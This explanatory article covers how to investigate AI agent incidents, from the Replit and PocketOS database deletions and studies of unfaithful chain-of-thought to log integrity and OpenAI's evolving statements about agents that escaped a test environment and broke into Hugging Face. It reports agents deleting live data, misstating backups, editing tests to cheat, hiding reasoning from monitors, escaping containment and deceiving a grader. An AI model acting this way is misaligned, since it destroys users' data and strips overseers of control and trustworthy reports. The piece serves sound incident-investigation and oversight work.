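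Lemkin complained about the fake data before he reported the deletion, so the agent can't have invented that data in response to his discovery, though news coverage often presented the two together as a cover-up. SaaStr also wrote that the agent had tried to conceal what it did. The agent's early message about an empty database is better evidence of concealment if the deletion was still in its transcript when it wrote the message, but nobody has published the transcript.

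In its most harmful statement, the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore databases and that it had destroyed every version. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. SaaStr later explained that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which makes a confident guess more likely than a lie. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) credits Lemkin with restoring the data, while a Fast Company passage reproduced on the Spanish blog *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

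Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced separate databases for development and live use, better backups, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. NDTV quotes his promise of a refund and a "postmortem to determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem. Lemkin told Nolan that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's claim that it had deleted the database, and found it was wrong. He presumably meant the loss wasn't permanent, since Masad had confirmed the deletion itself.

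### The PocketOS confession, line by line

Crane's agent wrote its confession after he asked why it had deleted the volume. Most statements in the confession are about things the session log or the rules file would show directly.

| Statement in the reply | Where to check it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The reasoning it wrote before the request | A lead on whether the agent misunderstood the volume |
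| It hadn't checked the volume or read Railway's documentation | The list of tool calls | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| Its rules forbade destructive git commands | The rules file | Nothing |
| Crane never asked it to delete anything | Crane's messages in the transcript | Nothing beyond those messages |
| It acted alone to fix the mismatched login details | The earlier reasoning and tool calls | A lead on its purpose |
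| "I violated every principle I was given" | Nowhere | A verdict in place of evidence |

The guess about staging is the most useful line in the confession, because an agent that mistakes a live volume for a test copy needs a different repair from one that knowingly deletes live data. But a model reading the transcript afterwards could infer that guess, as an engineer could, because it is the obvious explanation for the mistake. The agent's reasoning before the request is better evidence. If it already treats the volume as part of staging, it supports the confession, but if it doesn't mention the volume's purpose, the confession alone can't establish that the agent made this mistake.

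### What written reasoning leaves out

Reasoning written before an action is better evidence than a confession, but it can also omit what drove the action. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36% on a set of 13 tasks. Their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and gave other grounds for the wrong answers.

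Yanda Chen and colleagues tested the same idea in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (2026), which follows their design, uses six kinds of hint that all point to the same wrong answer. One cites a Stanford professor, and another claims to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, its reasoning should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models in the 2025 study disclosed the hint less than 20% of the time.

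We can put that figure into the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose an investigator thinks a hint is as likely as not to have driven an answer, then finds that the reasoning doesn't mention it. If a model mentions a hint 20% of the time when it relies on one, and never otherwise, silence is 0.8 times as likely if the hint drove the answer as if it didn't. The odds that the hint drove the answer move from 1:1 to 0.8:1, so the probability falls from 50% to about 44%. Silence in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that something played no part.

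Agents have a further problem because much of what they read comes from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compares hints in the user's message with hints in a tool's output, using this measure:

unacknowledged use = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of cases in which the model follows the hint, and V is the share of those in which its reasoning records a commitment to follow it. A model that follows 60% of hints and records that commitment in three quarters of those cases scores 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. All 15 models scored 0.03 to 0.21 higher when the hint came through a tool. An agent may therefore leave less trace in its reasoning when it acts on an instruction hidden in a web page or file than when it acts on one typed by a user.

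In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the models' reasoning a thought that Einstein must be left out, either because his name had become a tool of pseudoscience or because the model hated humans. The inserted reasoning clearly affected the answers. Without it, the models named the expected item more than 99% of the time. When the reason was hatred of humans, DeepSeek-R1 named it in 26% of answers and two Qwen models in about 8%.

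The researchers then asked why the item was missing. The models acknowledged the hateful reason in 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and the milder one in 14% to 71%. They often gave a more respectable reason instead, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Some of the omissions might have occurred because the software had removed the earlier reasoning from the model's view, leaving the model unable to report it. But at least one reply described the planted thought in detail, and removal wouldn't explain why disclosure was lowest for the worst reason, which is the kind investigators most need to hear about.

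### Whether models can report on themselves

Some experiments show models reporting on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked what it noticed. The models sometimes answered correctly. However, they can also make such claims up, and nobody inserts concepts into a model during ordinary use. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers removed the inserted pattern before asking the question and left the visible transcript unchanged. Under some prompts, the answers still carried information about which concept had been inserted. The paper claims only that models can report this kind of intervention, not that they can monitor their own states in general.

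*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four criteria for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate, the state must have caused it, the causal path must run inside the model and not through text it has already written, and the model must represent the state as its own instead of merely putting it into words. The Replit agent's statement that it "panicked" can't be shown to meet the first criterion, because nobody measured a state that the word could describe. It can't be shown to meet the third either, because the agent could have taken the idea from the transcript and Lemkin's anger.

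Models' ordinary self-reports match their behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that a model's direct answers about how it would act barely predict what it does, with a score of +0.04. Its answers about AI assistants in general did better, at +0.16, so what little the answers revealed was probably not specific to the model. Direct answers also understated harmful behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict the other's behaviour just as accurately as its own, which suggests that neither had useful inside information about itself.

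Training can make models more willing to confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then stated truthfully whether the answer was correct. They gave the trained and untrained models tasks with a second goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told them to keep that goal secret. The untrained model always denied having one. The trained model almost always admitted it, which raised the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms) from 0 to 0.98. It falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

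This is a promising way to find out what instructions an agent was following when the prompt is missing. It is less useful for finding out what the agent did, because the secret goals were written in the model's instructions and it confessed to them whether or not it had carried them out. Opening with "What is your secret objective?" produced more denials than opening with a multiple-choice question. Li and colleagues cite the Replit agent as reportedly having lied when its user questioned it about the deletion, but the exchange Lemkin posted shows it answering yes.

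### When reasoning exposes misconduct

The chain of thought can still be useful. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave coding agents 20 small tasks in which one of five tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, the function had to recognise palindromes, ignoring punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". An honest agent would fail the contradictory test and report the conflict. Editing the test or writing a special exception to pass it counted as cheating.

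Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6, Qwen and DeepSeek cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of runs. These three recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning in 95% of cases, but clearly disclosed it to the user in only 27%, so someone who read only their reports would have missed most of the problem. Asking GPT-5.6 about its intentions would not have revealed the problem either, because it never endorsed a shortcut when the researchers gave it workplace dilemmas beforehand. When the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no model cheated in any of 280 further runs. Unclear priorities therefore explain at least part of the behaviour, and an investigator could see the agents weighing those priorities in their reasoning.

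In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI caught models cheating during training by reading reasoning in which the models openly planned it. When the researchers penalised the models for incriminating thoughts, the models learned to cheat without writing those thoughts down. An investigator should ask whether the developer trained the model against a monitor that read its reasoning, because such training can remove this evidence.

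Hint experiments may also make reasoning look less informative than it is in a real incident. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but an agent that searches for a password, picks a target and builds a request has to take several dependent steps. The agent is more likely to write some of these steps down, and its tool calls record the rest.

After-the-fact explanations also have defenders. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that both people and model judges predicted a model's answers better after reading its explanations, though the size of the improvement depended on how the researchers varied the questions. People also became more confident, which helps only when the explanation is right. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations from models they had trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong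 ones with specific claims that were often false. An explanation may be a reasonable guide to a model's general habits and still be wrong about a particular action, such as deleting a database.

### Using an agent's statements

Reasoning that an agent writes before acting can corroborate other evidence, particularly when it includes a file, target or plan that matches the subsequent tool calls. An admission in this reasoning is stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the agent describes data as live before deleting it, that is good evidence that it recognised the data as live, whatever it writes later. A status report is good evidence of what the user could have known, but it can corroborate an action only if it matches the logs or the state of the affected system.

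Investigators can use concrete details in an agent's after-the-fact explanation, such as the Replit agent's command or the PocketOS agent's guess about staging, to find the relevant part of the log. They can then rely on the log rather than the explanation as evidence. Anyone who must question an agent should save the transcript first, ask what happened before suggesting an answer, and record every question. An investigator can also test how reliable the agent's confessions are by accusing a copy of it of something that the logs rule out. If the copy confesses to that too, the agent's other confessions are very weak evidence.

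An agent's apologies, severity scores, promises to do better and reports of panic prove nothing about what happened. Neither does its agreement with an accusation, or a claim about backups that it hasn't checked with a tool. Lemkin tried the rollback that the agent had told him was impossible, and found that his data was recoverable. Companies can give too much weight to a model's stated beliefs as easily as customers can, and Anthropic has admitted doing so.

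## Logs and transcripts: what they prove and how they are kept sound

An investigator who can't rely on an agent's later explanation needs records made while the agent was acting. The value of each record depends on what it covers, who wrote it and who could have changed it.

### Which record answers which question

| Record | Question it answers | Usual writer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | What rules did the model receive? | Harness |
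| User messages | What did the user ask for or forbid? | Harness |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and can someone run it again in the same way? | Harness, model developer |
| Tool calls and outputs | What did the model request, and what came back? | Harness |
| Chain of thought | What did the model write before it acted? | Model; the harness or developer stores it |
| Permissions in force | What could the agent do, and who approved it? | Harness, or the service that issues keys |
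| Infrastructure logs | Which programs ran, and which files changed? | The machine's operating system |
| Cloud provider's log | Which requests arrived, when, and with which key? | Cloud provider |
| Model developer's log | What passed between harness and model? | Model developer |

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes that these records can reveal into three groups. System factors stay the same from one use to the next, and include the training data, training methods, system prompt and harness. Contextual factors are specific to one occasion, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do. Cognitive errors are the most direct cause of the harm, but they result from system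 and contextual factors.

One of their examples is a customer support agent that looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice. The order service limits how many requests it accepts, and when it refuses one, the agent gives generic advice. Suppose a customer follows that advice and buys a part that doesn't fit. The customer's complaint would be the same whichever of the following causes contributed. The refusal is a contextual factor, and the tool's output should show it. If the harness dropped the error message before it reached the model, there is also a system fault. If the message reached the model but is never mentioned in its reasoning, the agent probably failed to notice it. If the agent reasoned that the missing history proved the customer had never ordered anything, it misunderstood the message.

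Ezell and colleagues also separate what an incident report should include from what companies should keep for investigators. The report should include the exact model and system version, the tools and what they allow, non-sensitive settings, and logs, redacted where necessary. Companies should keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component, the errors that tools returned, and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. That access record would help establish how the PocketOS agent got its token. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational changes, such as new operating procedures or approval rules, because software logs alone won't show that a company had recently stopped reviewing deletions.

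### Records written by the system under investigation

The harness writes most of the transcript, but it is also part of what the investigator is examining. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked at 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Such a record can mislead even if nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies left gaps like this in 19 of its 28 runs with one model, and each transcript looked complete. Deliberate changes are also a practical concern, since altered transcripts have turned up at OpenAI.

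Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Because Sonnet found nothing wrong with 51% of the altered records and 95% of the originals, an investigator who started at even odds would still put the chance of alteration at about 35% after Sonnet cleared a record.

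With the transcript, the same three models named what had gone wrong in the task in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. A transcript is therefore very useful for investigating an incident even when nobody can vouch for it, but the investigator then needs another record to confirm what it shows.

### A hash chain on three entries

Engineers often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry also contains the hash, or fingerprint, of the one before:

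fingerprint 1 = H(entry 1)

fingerprint 2 = H(entry 2 + fingerprint 1)

fingerprint 3 = H(entry 3 + fingerprint 2)

H is the function that calculates the fingerprint. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones, which commonly have 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent lists the volumes | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent deletes a volume | 7c1e | b408 |
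| 3 | Agent reports that it has finished | b408 | 52fa |

If someone later changes "deletes" to "reads" in entry 2, its fingerprint becomes, say, e93d, but entry 3 still contains b408, so the check fails. If someone removes entry 2, entry 3 refers to a fingerprint that no remaining entry has. Swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

The chain doesn't stop someone who can rewrite the whole log, because they can recalculate every fingerprint after the change. Deleting entry 3 from the end also leaves a valid chain of two entries. An investigator can detect either change only if somebody outside kept the original last fingerprint, 52fa. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly says that logs a company runs for itself still require others to trust the company.

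The outside keeper can be a timestamping service, a business partner or a public blockchain. Timestamping came first, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked fingerprints to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on it. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a blockchain for disputes between organisations, but accept that a cheaper service is enough if the parties have agreed in advance whom to trust.

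Even with an outside copy, a hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the harness wrote it. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the hash chain passed the check in all 28. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for the case of missing entries. If an agent sent a forbidden email and its log left the email out, that log could be identical to one from a day when the agent never sent it. Any test that reads only the log must give the same result for both days, so it can't establish that the agent followed the rule.

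### Copies held by separate parties

A second record, kept independently of the first, can show whether the first was altered. Dai and colleagues put a logging program outside the harness to record all traffic with the model, every program started and every file changed. They then compared this outside log with the harness's record. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or rewritten. In a test of 84 runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly.

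Two copies help less if one faulty component feeds the same false information to both, because they then count as one source. In another experiment, the researchers changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic also contained the false result. The operating system's exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

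Investigators also have to protect the copies they collect. British police guidance on digital evidence, last revised in 2012, sets out four principles. Nobody should change data that a court may rely on. Anyone who has to open the original must be competent to do so and able to explain the effects of their actions. Examiners must record every step, so that an independent person could repeat the work and get the same result. One person is responsible for seeing that everyone follows these rules. The chain of custody is the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did with it.

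The investigator should first suspend automatic deletion, since some copies of the records last only 30 days. The next step is to export each log, calculate its hash immediately, and write down who exported it, from which account, with which search filter and in which time zone. The filter matters because a search for failed requests would leave out a successful deletion. The investigator should then analyze only copies, and question the agent last, because questions may trigger compaction.

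### Deciding between two records that disagree

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an old test volume, the company's production volume disappears, and the two main records conflict.

| | Agent's transcript | Cloud provider's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time of deletion | 14:02:09 | 14:02:51 |
| Volume | Test | Production |
| Sender | The agent | One of the company's keys |
| Result | Success | Success |

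The times are 42 seconds apart, which could mean that there were two deletions or that the clocks disagree. To find out, the investigator should compare the clocks using a request that appears in both records. According to the transcript, the agent asked for a list of volumes at 14:01:50 and had the reply at 14:01:51. The provider's log shows that request arriving and the reply leaving at 14:02:32. The request can't have arrived before the agent sent it, so the provider's clock is at most 42 seconds ahead of the transcript's. It must also be at least 41 seconds ahead, because the provider sent the reply before the agent received it. The deletion at 14:02:09 in the transcript should therefore appear in the provider's log at about 14:02:50 or 14:02:51, and it does. The two entries probably describe one request, and a matching request number in both would make this almost certain.

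The investigator then checks which volumes still exist. If the test volume is there and the production volume is gone, the provider's log is right about the effect. That log is also more trustworthy because neither the agent nor the company could write to it. But the provider has its own interest in the dispute, because its software might have received a request for the test volume and deleted the production volume instead. The investigator should therefore ask the provider for the request as it arrived, as well as its record of the result.

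If the request to the provider named the production volume, the model developer's copy of the tool call can help show where the error arose. If that copy also names production, the transcript is false, and investigators need to find out why it reads "test". If the copy names the test volume, the model's call was correct and something between the model and the provider changed the target, perhaps a harness that looked up an outdated ID. If the company's machine has no record of sending the request, someone else may have used the key.

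A missing log entry needs more caution than a conflicting one. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented case in which a firm's agent may send attachments outside the firm only with a person's prior approval. No approval survives for one email, but the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Zhao and colleagues call this case undecidable because the approval may have existed. In another case, the mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth without it being logged, or a person may have used the account.

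One well-documented violation is enough to disprove a claim that an agent always followed a rule. To support the claim, the company needs a record that would have captured every violation. Records of approval need the same care. Zhao and colleagues also describe a third email, which a user had confirmed according to the agent's chat log. The approval server's log was complete and contained no approval, so the firm had broken its policy. The chat log may still correctly record a click under that user's name, but no log shows what the user understood when clicking.

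### What aircraft recorders have that agent logs lack

Airliners carry flight data recorders to help investigators establish what happened in an accident. US rules require large airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 measurements, including altitude, airspeed and the positions of the controls, and the recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. Because the list is shared, investigators can compare accidents across airlines and manufacturers. Agent developers have no common list, so a harness may save the model's request without the settings, or the settings without the request.

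The second difference is that a flight recorder is built to survive a crash. Under the usual standard, its memory unit must withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour of fire at 1,100°C and a month at a depth of 6,000 metres. An agent's log can be lost in the incident it records, because an agent that can delete files on a machine may delete its own transcript there, just as the PocketOS deletion removed the customer's backups along with the volume. Sending each entry to another system as it is written removes most of this risk.

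The law also determines who controls a flight recorder after an accident. A US aircraft operator must preserve it until the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody. The Board may not publish the cockpit voice recording, but it can release a transcript of the relevant parts. After most AI agent incidents, by contrast, the company whose conduct is in question keeps the logs and decides who sees them.

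The comparison with flight recorders is limited because they mostly store physical measurements from sensors, while an agent's log is largely text that the software produced about itself. An aircraft is also one object with one operator, but an agent's actions pass through several companies, so a single sealed box would miss much of the evidence. A draft audit architecture at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), where engineers develop internet standards, instead has each participant create records and link them to the other participants' records.

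### Proposed standards for agent logs

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose recording eight groups of data for every action: what the model proposed, which rules the harness checked, whether a person approved, what actually ran, what changed, which information the agent had read, which software versions were in use, and which other agent had delegated the task. Separate fields for the proposed and the executed action would have shortened the inquiry into the missing volume. Structured fields also make logs easier to search. When the researchers searched artificial data for safety-rule decisions, all the results of a structured search were relevant, compared with about 1.3% for a plain text search.

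*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with a hash chain and, for each action, an agent identity, a session number and an outcome. The log stores fingerprints of tool requests instead of the requests themselves. An investigator who already suspects a particular request can calculate its fingerprint and check it against the log, but can't read from the log, for example, which volume an agent deleted. Companies that want to keep the full text must store it in a separate system. Sharif, who works for a security company, submitted the format to the IETF as an individual. Sharif issued a second version in August 2026, but it is still a draft with no official standing.

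An IETF working group's broader draft on agent identity has minimum audit fields, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the authorisation decision and the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that these fields omit the details of the action, such as an email's recipient. A log could meet this minimum if it recorded that an agent was allowed to delete a volume but didn't identify the volume.

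Two formal standards on AI logging are further along. ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the final-draft stage in 2026, describes "common capabilities, requirements and a supporting information model" for recording events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. A European standard, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. The German engineering association VDE says it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and what deployers should monitor. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the EU AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to be able to keep logs. Both standards cover AI systems in general, so a company could follow them and still need to decide which records would settle a dispute about an agent.

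### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

Full transcripts contain private messages, customer data and sometimes passwords. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible, but acknowledge that this can remove the detail an investigator needs. Replacing names with codes only partly protects privacy, because people can sometimes be identified from what remains.

Encryption offers a better compromise. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that calculates its hash chain from fingerprints of the content, so the company can later erase the encrypted content and the chain still shows that an event occurred and what the system decided. Erasure protects the person whose data it was, but the investigator permanently loses the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so a company can open three of 1,000 entries for an auditor and keep the rest closed.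 The auditor then depends on the company to find the right three, and would need a way to demand more.

Protecting logs takes fewer resources than keeping everything in them. The full system in *Agent Flight Recorder* added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Those figures leave out most of the expense of storing long transcripts securely and paying people to manage access. Dai and colleagues' outside log took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough without repeated copies. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent handles money, holds a user's account or does other work in which mistakes could be serious, which is more realistic than keeping every conversation for years.

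The hardest disagreement is over whether to record the chain of thought, which can reveal how a developer trained its model. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their recorder, citing trade secrets, privacy, contracts that may forbid storing it, and differences between models. The recorder can still show which action a model proposed, but in the customer support example it couldn't show whether the agent overlooked the error or misunderstood it. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep the chain of thought and show it to investigators when an incident warrants it, without publishing it. Cockpit voice recordings set a useful precedent, because the law requires airlines to make them but limits who may hear them.

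## Company statements and how they change

Because the company behind an agent usually controls the logs, its statement is often the fullest account the public gets, but the company also has a lot to lose. Companies tend to publish before they have finished reading their own records, so their accounts change.

A company may change its statement for innocent or bad reasons: it may have found new evidence, be correcting an error, or be adding information it already had but left out. To tell these apart, an investigator compares the dated versions and asks when the company first had each fact. This is easier if the company dates its changes and leaves the old wording in place.

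### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents got out of their test environment and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on dozens of servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

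The link to OpenAI is well established because two companies found it in separate records. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its systems. In its own investigation, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

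### Ten weeks of statements

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were behind the break-in. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", said they had been trying to steal solutions to the test, and called its findings preliminary. The statement did not say when the activity began or when OpenAI noticed it.

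Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. One question was "How did it rationalize its behavior?", which nobody could answer without the agents' transcripts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before. A spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date. Reuters reported that an agent in internal tests had left notes in OpenAI's systems about getting around restrictions, but outsiders could not tell whether this was part of the same episode.

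On 28 July OpenAI added seven points to its statement. They appeared alongside a 23-page post-mortem from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed (Fortune, 2026). The next day OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was checking its understanding of the events, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would publish their own assessment of the agents' behaviour.

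OpenAI employees disclosed the message board in a talk on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a timeline from the talk that starts on 7 May with a training run for an unreleased model. He suspected that training was the key to what went wrong. OpenAI's technical report later gave some support to this, finding that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the main model.

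That report came out on 26 August, together with OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two documents give the same account of the events but differ on the agents' goals and in how strongly they criticise OpenAI's early response.

In early August OpenAI disclosed cases, separate from the break-in, in which its models reached the internet during other organisations' tests. In September outside researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had also been using a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks. OpenAI explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This is a weak reason for silence, because the wiki's owners had an interest in knowing and the number of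 similar episodes is evidence of how common the behaviour was. OpenAI also conceded that it needed standards for disclosing such incidents, and it published a framework on 16 September.

On 25 September, OpenAI updated *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a running page on its review. It said it had notified dozens of third parties, and that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. Coverage that day also put the number of incidents at roughly two dozen, an estimate for mid-September that did not come from OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, attributes the estimate to a person briefed on the matter, cited by Reuters. The Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, also includes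 a count of more than 15 incidents that OpenAI, outside researchers or Australia's prime minister had made public.

These figures are easy to confuse, but they don't conflict, because they count incidents found, incidents disclosed and organisations notified, and one incident can affect several organisations. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists OpenAI's categories, which range from bypassing access controls to "agent spam" (unwanted posts that somebody has to clean up), but its headline suggests dozens of break-ins.

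The leaked images also raise a question about OpenAI's August statement that the Hugging Face activity had "no impact on OpenAI's customer data". The images came from ChatGPT users who had not opted out of having their data used for training, and OpenAI had stripped identifying details from its copies. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, found it unclear whether the leak was part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters when the agents posted the images. If the leak was separate, the August statement was accurate but covered less than many readers would have assumed. If it was part of the same activity, the statement was wrong, unless OpenAI does not count training copies as customer data.

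### Four claims through the versions

| Claim | First version | Later version | Kind of change | Openly dated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it began | 21 July: no date | 5 August: May. 26 August: 8 July, with related activity from 20 April | New evidence, and an omission about early July | The accounts have dates, but none points out the change |
| Which models took part | 21 July: GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | 28 July: the second model was a prototype never meant for release | Correction | Yes, in an update above the original text |
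| What the agents were after | 21 July: solutions to the test | 26 August: most had the answer and wanted to satisfy the grader | New evidence that corrects the first version | No |
| When OpenAI knew | 21 July: its security team found the activity, no date | 26 August: warnings from late May, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Omission, later filled | The warnings have dates, but OpenAI does not say it had left them out |

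The incident has several possible starting dates. According to the technical report, agents first wrote a file to the shared internal service on 20 April and first left a message there on 12 May. They first used that service to reach the internet on 26 May. OpenAI dates the incident from 8 July, when agents regained internet access after a repair. The first intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems came on 11 July.

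These dates can all be right, but the choice between them affects how fast OpenAI's response looks. Its security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after 8 July and 54 days after 26 May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May to the July break-in. But it also says the main model trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and unintended internet access, and that such training probably made a message board a more obvious idea later. The May activity may therefore have helped cause the break-in without being part of the same attack.

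When OpenAI wrote its first statement, it already had a formal record of one part of the early history. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down the internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that somebody had gained administrator control. Neither the statement of 21 July nor the additions of 28 July mentioned this. The people who wrote them may not yet have connected the events of 5 July to the incident they were describing.

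OpenAI handled the correction about the models best. It put the new description in a dated update and left the original phrase, "pre-release model", in the text below, so anyone can compare them. OpenAI also said in the update that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the August report, a third model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. This doesn't contradict the July statement, which concerned only Hugging Face, and OpenAI says the third model was not intended for release either. But a reader who took the statement as a reassurance about the whole episode would have been misled. OpenAI does not say when it identified the third model, so readers can't tell whether it left the model out of the July update or had not yet identified it.

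The account of the agents' purpose changed most. An ExploitGym task requires a "flag", a code that an agent can normally obtain only by exploiting the flaw being tested. In July OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions. The August blog post says that most had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the answer. These further attacks were pointless because OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check.

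The technical report, published the same day, keeps the older explanation and describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Both explanations may be true of different agents or different days, since some of the early searches were for answers. The blog post's explanation of the break-in is better supported, because the post quotes the agents' messages about the grader, and METR and Redwood Research reached much the same conclusion from transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The difference matters because a developer can deal with stolen answers by restricting access to them, but agents that work for days to deceive a grader have a fault in their training that needs to be corrected.

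OpenAI said in its first statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the alert on 19 July, but that alert came three days after Hugging Face went public. A reader could easily have concluded from the statement that OpenAI noticed the activity while it was happening.

The August documents show that different people at OpenAI knew different things. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July still did not know about the message board. Nobody at the company appears to have known about the attack on Hugging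 Face until 20 July, but several people had known for weeks that agents were breaking the rules meant to contain them. The blog post admits fault, saying that these signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

### What OpenAI left out

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's post-mortem. Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report was almost all text, with a timeline at the end. It contained no code and quoted only one real agent message, a request for a missing file.

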